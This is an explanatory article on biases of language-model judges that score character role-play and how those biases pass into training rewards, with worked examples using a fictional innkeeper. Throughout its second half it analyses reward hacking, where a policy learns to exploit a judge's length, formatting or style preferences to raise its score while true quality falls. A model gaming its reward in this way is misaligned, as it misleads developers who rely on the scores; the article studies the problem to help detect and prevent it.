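# Biases of language-model judges in scoring character role-play, and their effect on rewards for training

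## Character role-play, language-model judges and reward models

In character role-play, a language model speaks as a particular person, such as a figure from a novel, someone from history, or a character that a user has made up. Wang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models*, list video games, tutoring and psychological companionship among its uses. To measure how well a model plays its part, researchers often use a second language model, called a *judge*, which reads the character's description and one or more replies, then gives a score or picks a winner. Developers also use the judge's verdicts as rewards in training, so the first model learns to produce whatever raises its score, whether that is better acting or just longer replies.

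### The task

*Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes role-playing, where the model takes on a persona, from personalisation, where the model adapts to the user's persona. A model that plays an innkeeper is role-playing, while a search assistant that remembers its user's allergies is personalised and raises different problems.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the task in compact notation in *CPO*, a paper on training models for role-play. The model takes a *profile* P, which describes the character, and the dialogue so far, q = {u₁, a₁, …, uₜ}, where each u is a turn by the user and each a is an earlier reply by the character. It then draws its next reply o from a distribution π(· | q, P). Here π is the *policy*, the usual name for a model in training, in this case the one that plays the character. Because the policy draws its replies at random,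 it can answer the same dialogue in quite different ways.

In an invented example, the character profile reads, "Hobb keeps the only inn on a mountain pass. He is curt, he dislikes strangers and he wants them gone by morning." A traveller comes in out of the rain and asks for a room. Reply A is "Two silver. Pay now. You're gone at dawn." Reply B is "Oh, you poor thing, you're soaked to the bone! Come and sit by the fire while I warm some stew for you. We don't get many guests this time of year, though a rider did stop this morning, and he asked after someone who looked a good deal like you. But never mind that now. Rest first, and we can talk when you've eaten."

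A has eight words and B has sixty-four. A clearly sounds like Hobb. B could come from almost any fictional innkeeper, except that it also introduces the rider and the beginnings of a plot.

### No answer key

A program can mark an arithmetic problem by comparing the model's answer with the right one. It can't mark Hobb's reply this way, because several different replies would suit his profile. He could name a price, send the traveller to the stable or jerk his thumb at the door.

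Some researchers scored role-play against a reference text anyway. According to *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), early studies relied on human experts, who were too slow and expensive for large systems, and a number of later studies borrowed BLEU and ROUGE, two metrics that count the words and short phrases a reply shares with the reference. Suppose the novel that Hobb comes from has him say "No rooms. Try the stable." Reply A contains none of those five words, so Reply B scores higher because it contains one of them, "the".

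Researchers then began scoring replies without a reference. Some trained *reward models*, which learn from preference data to give any reply a numerical score. According to Wang and colleagues, the first reward model made for role-play was CharacterRM, which came with a Chinese role-play benchmark called CharacterEval. Others prompted a strong general-purpose model to act as judge. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had already studied that approach systematically in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. However, only ten of the eighty questions in their benchmark were about role-play; the rest covered areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

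A few role-play tests ask narrower questions so that they can use an answer key. RoleEval, for example, has 6,000 multiple-choice questions about 300 characters. But *TRACE Bench* (2026), a role-play test from the Chinese company Kuaishou, points out that a model can know every fact about a character and still fail to stay in character. *ArcANE* (2026) comes closer to the real task. Its test items include a reference action and line of thought for a given phase of a novel, and a judge scores how well a free reply matches them. It still needs a judge because two replies can express the same intention in completely different words.

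### What judges look for

*RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of reward models for role-play and defines seven capabilities. Most fall into four categories that recur across the field under various names.

*Fidelity* means that the character's identity, tone, behaviour and outlook match the profile, even when the user tries to make the character depart from it. *Coherence* means that the reply fits what came before and doesn't contradict it. *Narrative progress* covers introducing new conflict or suspense, changing scenes smoothly, and building on what the user adds to the story. *Appeal*, which Ding and colleagues call attractiveness, means holding the user's interest through expressive language, tension and feeling. Their list also includes safety and instruction-following, where a refusal counts as good if it stays in character.

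These qualities can conflict. Hobb's terse reply is better on fidelity and the warm one is better on progress. Both are coherent, and it is unclear which is more appealing. *MOA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar conflict in training, where long replies with bullet points tend to score well on knowledge of the character but drift from the way the character talks.

*TRACE Bench* treats two further difficulties as especially important for role-play. In "criterion entanglement", the judge merges fluency, length, theatricality and fidelity into one overall impression. In "evaluation blindness", the judge has to score a criterion even though the dialogue holds no evidence on it. Hobb's eight words don't show whether he would remember the traveller's name twenty turns later, but a judge told to rate his memory will still return a number. The Kuaishou team checked free conversations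 released by another benchmark and found that they touched only 73.74 per cent of the key points in the characters' profiles.

### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

In *single scoring*, a judge gives a numerical score to one reply at a time. In *pairwise scoring*, it compares two replies to the same dialogue and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. In *group scoring*, it scores or ranks a whole set of replies together. Some papers, such as *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), call these methods pointwise, pairwise and listwise.

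Comparing every reply with every other takes a lot of computation because, as Zheng and colleagues noted, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Ye and colleagues sample sixteen replies to each dialogue in training. Comparing all of them in pairs would take 120 judgments, while scoring each reply separately would take sixteen and judging them as a group would take one.

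The extra calls make the judge better at telling replies apart. A judge that scores Hobb's two replies separately may well give both a 7. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested this outside role-play, on items whose true value the experimenters could compute, and both of its judges were more accurate when they compared items than when they scored them. One judge gave so many 0s and 9s that half the pairs tied on score, but only 2.7 per cent tied when the same judge ranked the items.

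A forced choice can also produce a winner when a judge scores two replies about equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of good replies fifty times each and also scored each reply alone. On a ten-point scale, the scores within a pair differed by an average of 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, with no significant difference overall, but the judges still picked winners when comparing the pairs.

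Benchmarks also differ in how much text is scored at once. *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (2026) describes two common ones. In CharacterEval, a reward model rates one reply from 1 to 5 on each of twelve metrics. In CoSER, which draws its scenes from novels, a judge reads a whole simulated conversation of thirty turns. Each of CoSER's four dimensions starts at 100, and the judge deducts points for the flaws it finds. Over a long conversation, a character may forget things or soften, which a single reply cannot show. The length also makes it harder to tell which line affected the score.

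Most judges work from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. Some rubrics are loose. The pairwise prompt that Ding and colleagues use names seven factors, from character consistency to safety, and asks which reply is "overall better". Others are much more detailed. *TRACE Bench* breaks 200 test cases into 5,498 checklist items, about 27 for each, and ties every item to evidence in the dialogue. But *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a list of criteria does not fix their relative importance. If the rubric asks for both fidelity and narrative progress, the judge still has to decide how much each should count in Hobb's case.

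### From verdicts to rewards

The simplest use of a judge's verdicts is to rank models, as *TRACE Bench* does with 26 of them. A mistaken verdict puts a model in the wrong place in the ranking.

Developers can also use a judge's verdicts as training data. The judge picks the better reply in each pair, and developers either fit a reward model to these choices or train the policy on the pairs directly, a method called direct preference optimisation. Liao and colleagues cite an earlier system, COMEDY, that used the direct method with preference pairs made by GPT-4.

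In the third use, the judge's score serves as the reward during training. Liao and colleagues have GPT-4o score every reply against separate rubrics for basic dialogue, knowledge of the persona and style. Ye and colleagues have an open model, Qwen2.5-72B, score a group of replies together. No human needs to read any of the replies between the judge's scoring and the policy update.

Where developers have pairs and want a number for any new reply, the standard tool is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

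P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function r is the reward model. If it gives Hobb's terse reply 1.5 and the warm one 0.5, the difference is 1. Since sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, the model predicts that the terse reply wins about 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices probable. For each pair, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual winner. If the label says A, the penalty is 0.31. If the label says B, it is 1.31, and the training step makes a larger change, raising B's score and lowering A's. People can supply labels with less effort by ranking several replies. Ding and colleagues had annotators put five replies in order, which yields up to ten pairs. The formula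 also works when a judge supplies the labels, but r then learns to imitate that judge, including its habits.

### Bias, noise and disagreement

Suppose a judge prefers the warm innkeeper. Before anyone calls this an error, it matters how the verdict came about.

It may be *noise*, variation in how a judge rates the same text, with no consistent direction. Ye and colleagues give the example of a reply that scores 0.8 once and 0.7 or 0.9 another time. In Yagubyan's experiment, an average of 13.6 per cent of verdicts differed from the same judge's majority verdict. About a third of the questions never produced a flip, and 28 per cent flipped more than a fifth of the time. The average is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality. Only two of the 29 tasks were role-play. Repeating the judgement helps with noise. On average, a majority of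 eleven votes was enough to recover the fifty-vote verdict with 95 per cent probability.

Asking a judge fifty times instead of once does not reduce *bias*, a systematic shift in its verdicts caused by something other than the quality it has to assess. If reply B wins because it is eight times as long, the judge has *length bias*. If it wins because it came first in the prompt, that is *position bias*, and if it wins because the judge or a related model wrote it, *self-preference*. One of Yagubyan's judges, GPT-4o-mini, favoured the first reply in 21 of the 29 majority verdicts.

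Hobb's two replies differ in length, warmth and plot, so we cannot tell from them which bias affects the judge, or whether any does. To isolate length, an experimenter would have to pad Hobb's own line with words that add nothing and see whether the verdict changed.

Whether a preference counts as bias also depends on what the judge is asked. If the judge is asked only about fidelity, choosing B because of the mysterious rider is a mistake. If the judge is asked which reply is better overall, the same choice is defensible, and a human reader might make it too. One reader wants Hobb to stay in character, while another is tired of being snubbed and wants the story to start. This is *legitimate disagreement*. Both readers can see that A is more in character and that B does more for the plot, and still prefer different replies.

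Cao and colleagues also found this pattern, though mostly outside role-play. They had 21 language-model judges compare 50,013 pairs of replies, overall and on 87 separate attributes. They excluded two judges with severe position bias. When two of the remaining judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9 per cent of attribute comparisons, though agreement was lower on some attributes that mattered a great deal, such as factual accuracy (64.2 per cent). In a small companion study, seven human raters agreed with each other 57.6 per cent of the time on the winner and 92.8 per cent on the attributes. The researchers had picked the 21 cases in that study because models disagreed about them, so the results show that the pattern occurs in people but are weak evidence of how common it is.

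Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested whether experts' stated criteria help a language model imitate their scoring. They edited a model to imitate each of nine experts who had scored business proposals, first with only the expert's background and then with the expert's stated criteria as well. Adding the criteria made the imitation worse for seven of the nine. Business proposals are very different from character role-play, and the experts wrote out their criteria after scoring, but the result is a reason to doubt that writing readers' priorities into a longer rubric will settle every dispute about a character.

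Standard methods tend to lose the distinction between mild preference and disagreement. If 73 readers in 100 prefer reply A to reply B, the Bradley-Terry formula fits a gap of 1 between the replies' scores, whether every reader mildly favours A or 73 are certain of A and 27 are certain of B. Pooled labels can mislead in a similar way when researchers check a judge against people. On software-writing tasks, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that judges often seemed to match or surpass human raters on a pooled label, but that the humans did better in a matched comparison.

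Another option is to leave out disputed cases. Ding and colleagues keep a pair in their benchmark only if the winner is strictly better on at least one quality and no worse on any other. After this and the earlier checks, 172 of the initial 1,000 pairs remained. The resulting labels are clean, and the benchmark tests judges on cases that readers can settle, so it would exclude Hobb's two replies.

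## How a judge's bias becomes a training reward

A benchmark can leave out pairs that readers dispute, but a training run usually scores whatever the policy writes, thousands of replies at a time, and every score changes the policy slightly. The harm a biased judge does in training depends less on the size of the bias than on which features of a reply trigger it. A judge can overrate every reply by the same wide margin without doing damage, while a slight bias toward long replies can reverse what the policy learns.

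### The parts of a score

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term covers all of the judge's habits and depends on the text of the reply. The paper also uses the sum to define *reward hacking*, which occurs when the average bias term rises during training while average true quality stays level or falls. A policy whose replies grow longer and better at the same time is not reward hacking by this definition, even if some of its reward comes from the judge's bias.

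Developers see only the total score, so if the average climbs from 0.70 to 0.85, they cannot tell whether the character has become more convincing or the replies just contain more of the features the judge scores highly. Scoring the same reply repeatedly reveals only the random variation in its scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), twelve judge models rated single replies ten times each, and the ratings varied with the random seed and clustered near the top of the scale. To observe a bias as well, Wang, Hao and colleagues added one of their own design to a judge so that they could track it separately.

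The sum is a simplification because it gives padding the same bonus regardless of the reply's quality, whereas a real judge may penalize length only in bad writing. The approximation is probably good enough when replies are of roughly similar quality, as they tend to be when a policy answers the same dialogue several times.

### True quality when readers differ

A bigger difficulty is that the equation has only one number for quality. Suppose a reader who cares about character gives Hobb's terse reply 0.9 and the warm one 0.4, while a reader who wants the plot to start gives them 0.5 and 0.8. The terse reply averages 0.7 and the warm one 0.6. If a judge gives the warm reply 0.8, its error is 0.2 against the average, 0.4 against the first reader's score, and zero against the second's.

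Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task *indeterminate* when more than one rating can be correct. They trace the variation in human ratings to real differences in how people interpret the task, to lapses of attention, and to the rule that a rater must choose one option even when two seem reasonable. In their notation,

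O = F(Eθ*)

Here θ* describes which sets of options a population of raters would endorse on a careful reading, E adds their mistakes, F turns each set into a single pick, and O is the distribution of picks that researchers collect. If a hundred readers all think both of Hobb's replies are fine, a forced choice might still split them 60 to 40, and they would appear to disagree about the replies.

In this model, θ* counts as the truth, and it is a distribution over readers. A training reward has to be a single number, so the developers must decide how to reduce θ* to one. They could take the average over a stated group of readers, or ask only about fidelity. The calculations below work with either choice, provided that it stays fixed. Until the developers choose, the claim that a judge is biased towards warm replies has no definite meaning.

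Some of a judge's preferences are biases by almost anyone's standard. Few readers would think better of Hobb's line for forty words of padding, so a judge that does has a length bias. Humour is at the other extreme. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) had people rate how funny they personally found a set of invented acronyms, and it notes that reasonable people often disagree about this. For much of role-play, readers agree less than they do about padding but more than they do about humour.

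### Group-relative training

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to solve mathematical problems, introduced *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. An older method, PPO, needs a second model, often about as large as the policy, to predict how well a reply should score. GRPO doesn't need this second model because it compares each reply's score with those of other replies to the same dialogue. Ye and colleagues use GRPO as their baseline for role-play.

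The policy first writes a group of G replies to one dialogue. The judge scores them, giving r₁ to r_G. Each reply then gets an *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The standard deviation, std(r), measures how widely the scores spread. It is the square root of the average squared distance between the G replies' scores and their mean. If all the scores are equal, the advantages are zero. Training then makes the words in replies with positive advantages more probable and those in replies with negative advantages less probable. A limit on the size of each update stops a single group from changing the policy too much, and a separate penalty helps keep the policy close to a reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before training.

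The formula discards much of the information in the judge's scores. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) points out that the advantages stay the same if every score goes up by the same amount or every score doubles. In a group of two, they depend only on which reply scored higher. Scores of 0.80 and 0.81 produce advantages of −1 and +1, and so do scores of 0.20 and 0.90.

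### What cancels and what doesn't

For example, a policy might write four replies for Hobb with true qualities of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.60, where the best reply is also the shortest. A judge with no bias or noise would give exactly these scores. Their mean is 0.7125 and their standard deviation is about 0.074, so the best reply gets an advantage of (0.80 − 0.7125) / 0.074, or about +1.18.

If the judge scores everything 0.1 too high, the mean also rises by 0.1, so subtracting the mean leaves all four advantages unchanged.

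Even a judge's dislike of surly characters cancels in this way. The judge will score Hobb's replies lower than a cheerful barmaid's, but all four replies in the group play Hobb, so they all lose the same amount. A preference for a more cheerful Hobb does not cancel, since some of the four replies will be more cheerful than others.

Length doesn't cancel either. Give the judge a bonus of 0.1 for every 50 words above 40:

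| Words | True quality | Length bonus | Judge's score | Advantage from true quality | Advantage from judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | +1.18 | −1.51 |
| 90 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.85 | +0.51 | −0.30 |
| 140 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 | −0.17 | +0.90 |
| 190 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | −1.52 | +0.90 |

The best reply was the most encouraged and is now the most discouraged, while the worst now ties for the most encouraged. Training on this group would teach the policy to write longer and worse replies. Making the judge stricter overall or shrinking its scale would not help, because the formula removes both changes. The effect depends on how large the length bonus is compared with the differences in quality. Going from 40 words to 190 gains 0.30 from the bonus and loses 0.20 in quality. If the longest reply had been much worse, with a quality of 0.20 for example, its score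 would have been 0.50, and the bonus would not have made up for its low quality.

The bias also persists after each update. After a few rounds, the policy might typically write 150 words, and the next group might range from 100 to 200. The longest reply in that group gets the same extra credit over the shortest as it would have at the start. Replies keep getting longer until something stops the growth, such as a length cap or a loss of quality that outweighs the bonus.

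Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, diagnose hacking by tracking a policy's scores from both the judge that trains it and a stronger judge. They argue that a fixed bias in either judge would only shift that judge's curve up or down, so it couldn't make one curve rise while the other falls. This is true if the bias adds the same amount to every reply's score. But a fixed rule such as "0.1 per 50 words" adds more as replies get longer, so it can produce this divergence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't by itself rule out that the stronger judge's errors change as the policy changes.

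Even a constant bias can do harm when the scale has a maximum. If scores are capped at 1.00 and the judge adds 0.3 to each, the four replies score 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.90. The advantages are then about +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. The policy still learns to avoid the worst reply, but it no longer learns to prefer the best reply to the other two. Single ratings cluster near the top of the scale in practice, so this problem may matter more for role-play than the cancellation of a constant bias suggests.

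Replies can also grow longer in training for a reason unrelated to the judge. The original form of GRPO averages each reply's update over the reply's length, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that this creates a length effect. Under the perfect judge, the 190-word reply has an advantage of −1.52, or about −0.008 per word, whereas a 40-word reply with the same advantage would get −0.038 per word. Bad replies are therefore penalized less per word when they are long, and good replies are reinforced more per word when they are short. The paper's experiments used mathematics and an automatic answer check instead of a judge, and wrong answers were considerably shorter without this division and the division by the standard deviation. So if a role-play model becomes wordier in training, the judge is an obvious possible cause, but the training formula needs to be ruled out as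 well.

### Noise at full volume

Suppose that four replies are equally good but the judge scores them 0.79, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, so the differences are noise. The mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is about 0.007, which makes the advantages −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The top-scored reply is only 0.01 above the mean, yet it gets a larger advantage than the best reply in the table, which was actually better than average.

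Ye and colleagues call this "error amplification" and consider it a particular problem for role-play, where similar replies often fall within a narrow range of scores. The effect grows with group size. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, calculates that when one reply in a group of eight scores slightly above the other seven, which tie, it gets an advantage of 2.47 and the rest get −0.35. (The paper divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation, which makes the numbers slightly smaller than the definition above would.) A single correct answer among seven wrong ones would produce the same advantages. Because the formula gives every group with any spread the same total weight, a dialogue whose replies get nearly equal scores influences the policy as much as one with a clear winner.

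*RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the error in the estimated update. For a given amount of noise, the bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. If the rewards for replies to one dialogue have a quarter of the variance of those for another, the bound is four times as high.

Noise also dilutes any real signal. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) writes each reward as true utility plus noise and notes that the standard deviation in the formula then includes both. If true quality varies across Hobb's replies with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the combined standard deviation is about 0.051. A reply whose true quality is one standard deviation above average then has an expected advantage of only about 0.2, while the noise in that advantage has a standard deviation close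 to 1.

The same paper tested leaving out the division by the standard deviation while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on open-ended requests, with scores from a reward model. Without the division, the win rate on creative-writing prompts rose from 61.1 to 68.1 per cent, although the margins of error overlap slightly and the wins were decided by GPT-4o, another judge with its own biases. The division made little difference on mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong.

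Over many groups, noise gives the extra hundredth to different kinds of reply, so much of the training is wasted. A bias favors the same kind every time, and the division magnifies small biases just as it magnifies noise. Take four equally good replies of 40, 42, 44 and 46 words. Under the length rule above, a noiseless judge that could report such fine differences would score them 0.800, 0.804, 0.808 and 0.812, and the advantages would be −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Six extra words raise the score by only 0.012, but the advantages are as large as they would be if the scores were spread much further apart. The closer the replies are in quality, the smaller the bias needed to determine what the policy learns.

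### The penalty for straying

Training usually includes a penalty that grows as the policy departs from the reference model. The common measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more probable the new policy makes each reply than the reference did. In its simplest form, training tries to maximise

average score − β × KL(policy, reference)

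where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy has a known form:

best policy(reply) ∝ reference(reply) × exp(score / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities still have to add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof and traces versions of the result through statistical physics and control theory. The core of it takes a line. Call the policy on the right-hand side p*, and let Z be the total that makes its probabilities add up to 1. For any policy p, the quantity to maximise then equals

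β log Z − β × KL(p, p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at p = p*.

The policy's odds between two replies are therefore the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(difference in score / β). *GARDO* (2025) uses this to explain reward hacking in image generators. Suppose two of Hobb's replies are equally good and equally likely under the reference model, but the judge overrates one of them by 0.1. With β at 0.05, the policy writes the overrated reply exp(2), or about 7.4, times as often as the other.

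The four replies in the table show the effect on a larger scale. If the reference model writes each of them a quarter of the time, their average quality is about 0.71. With β at 0.05 and a perfect judge, the best policy would write the 40-word reply 66 per cent of the time and the 190-word reply 1 per cent of the time, raising average quality to 0.78. With the length-biased judge, those shares become 5 and 40 per cent. The judge's average score rises from 0.86 to 0.89 and the average length from 115 words to 147, while average true quality falls from about 0.71 to 0.67. This is reward hacking by the definition of Wang, Hao and colleagues, but a chart of the judge's scores would show only a modest improvement.

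A stronger penalty would reduce the effect of the judge's bias, but it would also reduce the effect of real improvements. Raising β to 0.2 cuts the factor from 7.4 to 1.6 for a score difference of 0.1, whether that difference comes from bias or from better role-play. A developer who doesn't trust the judge can use β to limit how far the policy follows it, but the policy will then learn less when the judge is right.

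GRPO doesn't lead to quite this optimum. Vojnovic and Yun show that dividing by the standard deviation, together with the way GRPO estimates its penalty, gives a different formula, though it still favours replies with higher scores. They also suggest that with a typical β of 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath* and close to that in a widely used software library, the reward may largely outweigh the reference model. The factor of 7.4 therefore indicates roughly how sensitive training can be, but doesn't predict the result of any given run. Some developers drop the penalty when a program can check the answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* explains that they can do this because such checks stay reliable however the policy changes, which is hardly true of a judge scoring role-play.

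### Biased labels

A bias can also reach the policy indirectly, through the preference labels that developers use to fit a reward model. These labels may come from a judge or from people. If they favour longer replies, the reward model will too.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer replies win too often in preference datasets. It cites an estimate that a simple preference for length matches 57.1 per cent of the human labels in Chatbot Arena, a large collection of user votes. It also cites earlier work that found that training with a reward model greatly amplifies a small bias of this kind.

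A rough calculation shows how training can amplify a bias towards length. Suppose longer replies win 57.1 per cent of the time among otherwise equal pairs. The odds are 57.1 to 42.9, or 1.33, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into a reward gap of log 1.33, about 0.29. Training with a KL penalty then multiplies the policy's odds of writing the longer reply by the label odds raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, that factor is 1.33^10, or about 17. The policy would favour length as mildly as the voters did only at β = 1. The calculation overstates the bias in one respect, since some of those longer replies won because they were better.

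Reward models pick up other biases in the same way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and prompted judges on assistant tasks. The models and judges preferred replies with more visible structure 89.5 per cent of the time and wordier ones 60.1 per cent of the time. Across all the biases tested, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. The study looked for the source of these biases in the data used to train popular reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined whether reward models also favour the style of particular language models, perhaps because those models wrote or labelled so much of the training data. On average, this effect explained only about 1 per cent of the variance in how replies ranked, but it explained 4 to 16 per cent for some reward models.

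Developers have to correct the bias differently on the two routes. When a judge scores replies directly, changing the prompt or the judge changes the reward immediately. When the bias is in the labels, replacing the judge has no effect until the developer relabels the pairs and refits the reward model. Direct preference optimisation has the same weakness. On either route, using several judges only partly helps, because averaging reduces the biases peculiar to one judge but not those they share. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns of this limit in its own method.

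### What a policy can exploit

A policy can raise its reward through a judge's bias only if it can affect the feature the judge favors. It controls the length, warmth and formatting of its responses, so it can exploit biases about any of these. The same tricks also work across dialogues. Yang and colleagues give the example of a policy that begins every answer with a bulleted summary and so satisfies the criterion "well-organized" whatever the question. A role-play policy that has learned to add a sigh and a meaningful glance to each line could satisfy the criterion "expressive" in the same way.

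The policy also has to stumble on the trick. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which mistakes in a reward affect training. They use a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact updates, and in the plainest case a reply gains ground at a rate equal to

current probability × advantage

A greatly overrated reply therefore has little influence if the policy almost never writes it. If Hobb answers with a bulleted list once in ten thousand replies, a group of sixteen will contain one about once in 625 dialogues. A bias towards length can affect nearly every group, because nearly every group has a longest reply. The protection for rare replies doesn't last for ever, though. The guarantee Shang and colleagues prove covers a set period of training, and the longer the period, the rarer the reply has to be at the start. Wang, Hao and colleagues call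 how easily a policy finds a bias its "discoverability", and they measured large differences between biases in their training runs.

A score that is too high is also usually harmless if it is still below the policy's average. If the judge gives a dreadful reply 0.5 instead of 0.2 and the policy averages 0.7, training still makes that reply less likely. Some errors even help. A policy can settle on a passable reply that it writes often and take a very long time to move on to a better one that it writes rarely. For Hobb, the passable reply might be that of a generic friendly innkeeper. A judge that scored friendly innkeepers too low would help the policy learn sooner to play him as rude, as it should.

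Position bias works differently, because a reply's content doesn't affect where it appears in the prompt. When a judge scores one reply at a time, there is no position to favour. When it scores a whole group, the replies all come from the same policy in no particular order, so a bonus for the first one behaves like noise. The noise can be large. If four replies are equally good and the first gets a bonus of any size, such as 0.1, its advantage is +1.73 and the others get −0.58. But the policy can't learn to earn the bonus, because it goes to a different sort of reply each time.

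Position bias mainly damages the labels. Suppose that readers prefer Hobb's terse reply 73 times in 100, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. A judge agrees with them, except that in 30 per cent of comparisons it picks whichever reply comes first, regardless of content. If the order is random, the terse reply wins 66 times in 100. It still ranks higher, but the fitted reward gap shrinks to 0.67.

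A fixed order does more harm. If the warm reply always comes first, the terse one wins only 51 times in 100 and the gap shrinks to 0.04. If the terse reply always comes first, the gap grows to 1.46. This can easily happen by accident, such as when a script lists the old model's reply before the new model's in every pair. The position bias then becomes a bias towards the old model. A reward model can learn to favour any habit that sets the old model apart, such as shorter sentences or fewer stage directions, and a policy can exploit that preference.

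A policy can partly exploit a judge's self-preference. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, a judge rated outputs from OpenAI's GPT models 0.33 points higher on average than human raters did, and outputs from Anthropic's Claude models 0.16 points higher. A ranking of models would cancel the shared 0.16 but still favour GPT by 0.17. In GRPO, every reply in a group comes from one policy, so a flat bonus for that policy's family would cancel. But a judge that reads unlabelled text can only respond to features of the writing, and those vary from one reply to the next. Replies that sound more like the model family the judge favours get a higher advantage, so the policy can learn to write that way more often.

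## Experiments that change a reply's position, length or formatting

The length bonus of 0.1 per 50 words in the Hobb example was invented. Researchers measure the biases of real judges by holding the content of a reply fixed, changing one feature and counting how many verdicts change.

### How the experiments work

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, write a verdict as a function of three things:

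verdict = f(Q, Z, C)

Q is how well the replies do the task, Z covers features of the replies unrelated to the task, and C is the context around the replies, including their order. A judge is biased if a change in Z or C systematically shifts its verdicts while Q stays the same. The researchers distinguish this from *judgment error*, where the judge gets Q wrong. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made an arithmetic error, whatever the reply's tone or layout. Bias and judgment error are harder to tell apart in role-play. A judge that picks the warm innkeeper may favor warmth, or it may have missed the word "curt" in Hobb's profile.

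One common design is an equal-pair test, which uses two replies that deserve a tie. In Sadman Kabir Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), a judge's bias score is the share of pairs in which it picks the reply with the feature being tested, minus the share in which it picks the other reply. A judge scores +0.4 if it picks the longer reply in 60 per cent of pairs and the shorter one in 20 per cent, and declares the rest ties.

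A handicap test starts from a pair in which people prefer one reply and gives the feature to the worse one. Zhou, Huang and colleagues then calculate a "bias sensitivity rate":

rate = verdicts that go from right to wrong / verdicts that were right at first

If a judge picks the better reply in 80 of 100 pairs, then abandons that choice in 20 of those 80, its rate is 25 per cent.

An equal-pair test can reveal a slight preference that a handicap test can miss, because in a handicap test the preference has to outweigh a difference in quality. Group-relative training is more like the equal-pair test, since a policy's replies to the same dialogue tend to be about equally good. A low rate of biased choices in a handicap test is therefore only partly reassuring if the judge will be used for rewards.

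Noise can look like bias in either design, because some verdicts would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. Researchers can check for this by repeating the original prompt, or by comparing how many verdicts moved towards the feature with how many moved away from it.

### Position

Testing for position bias requires no rewriting. The researcher shows the judge a pair in both orders and checks whether the same reply wins.

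Zheng and colleagues tested for position bias in 2023 with MT-Bench, their set of eighty questions in eight categories. They had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, then showed each pair of very similar answers to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65.0 per cent of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in 30.0 per cent. GPT-3.5 was consistent in 46.2 per cent of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8 per cent. Claude-v1's bias was partly towards the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, the share of cases in which it favoured the first answer fell from 75.0 to 11.2 per cent.

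Zheng and colleagues also measured consistency by category. For role-play it was 68.0 per cent, with 30.0 per cent of verdicts favouring the first reply and 2.0 per cent the second. This was well above writing (42.0 per cent) and the humanities (36.0 per cent) but below mathematics and coding (both 86.0 per cent). With only ten questions in each category, the exact order means little. Consistent verdicts aren't necessarily accurate, and they point out that judges were often confidently wrong about mathematics.

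Position mattered much less when one answer was clearly better. When GPT-4 judged answers from GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, which performed at a similar level, its verdict stayed the same after the answers were swapped in 67.5 per cent of cases. The figure was 98.8 per cent when it compared GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model.

A larger study by Shi, Ma and colleagues, also called *Judging the Judges*, followed this up with 15 judges and more than 150,000 comparisons. The tasks came from MT-Bench and from DevBench, a software-development benchmark. The study uses three measures:

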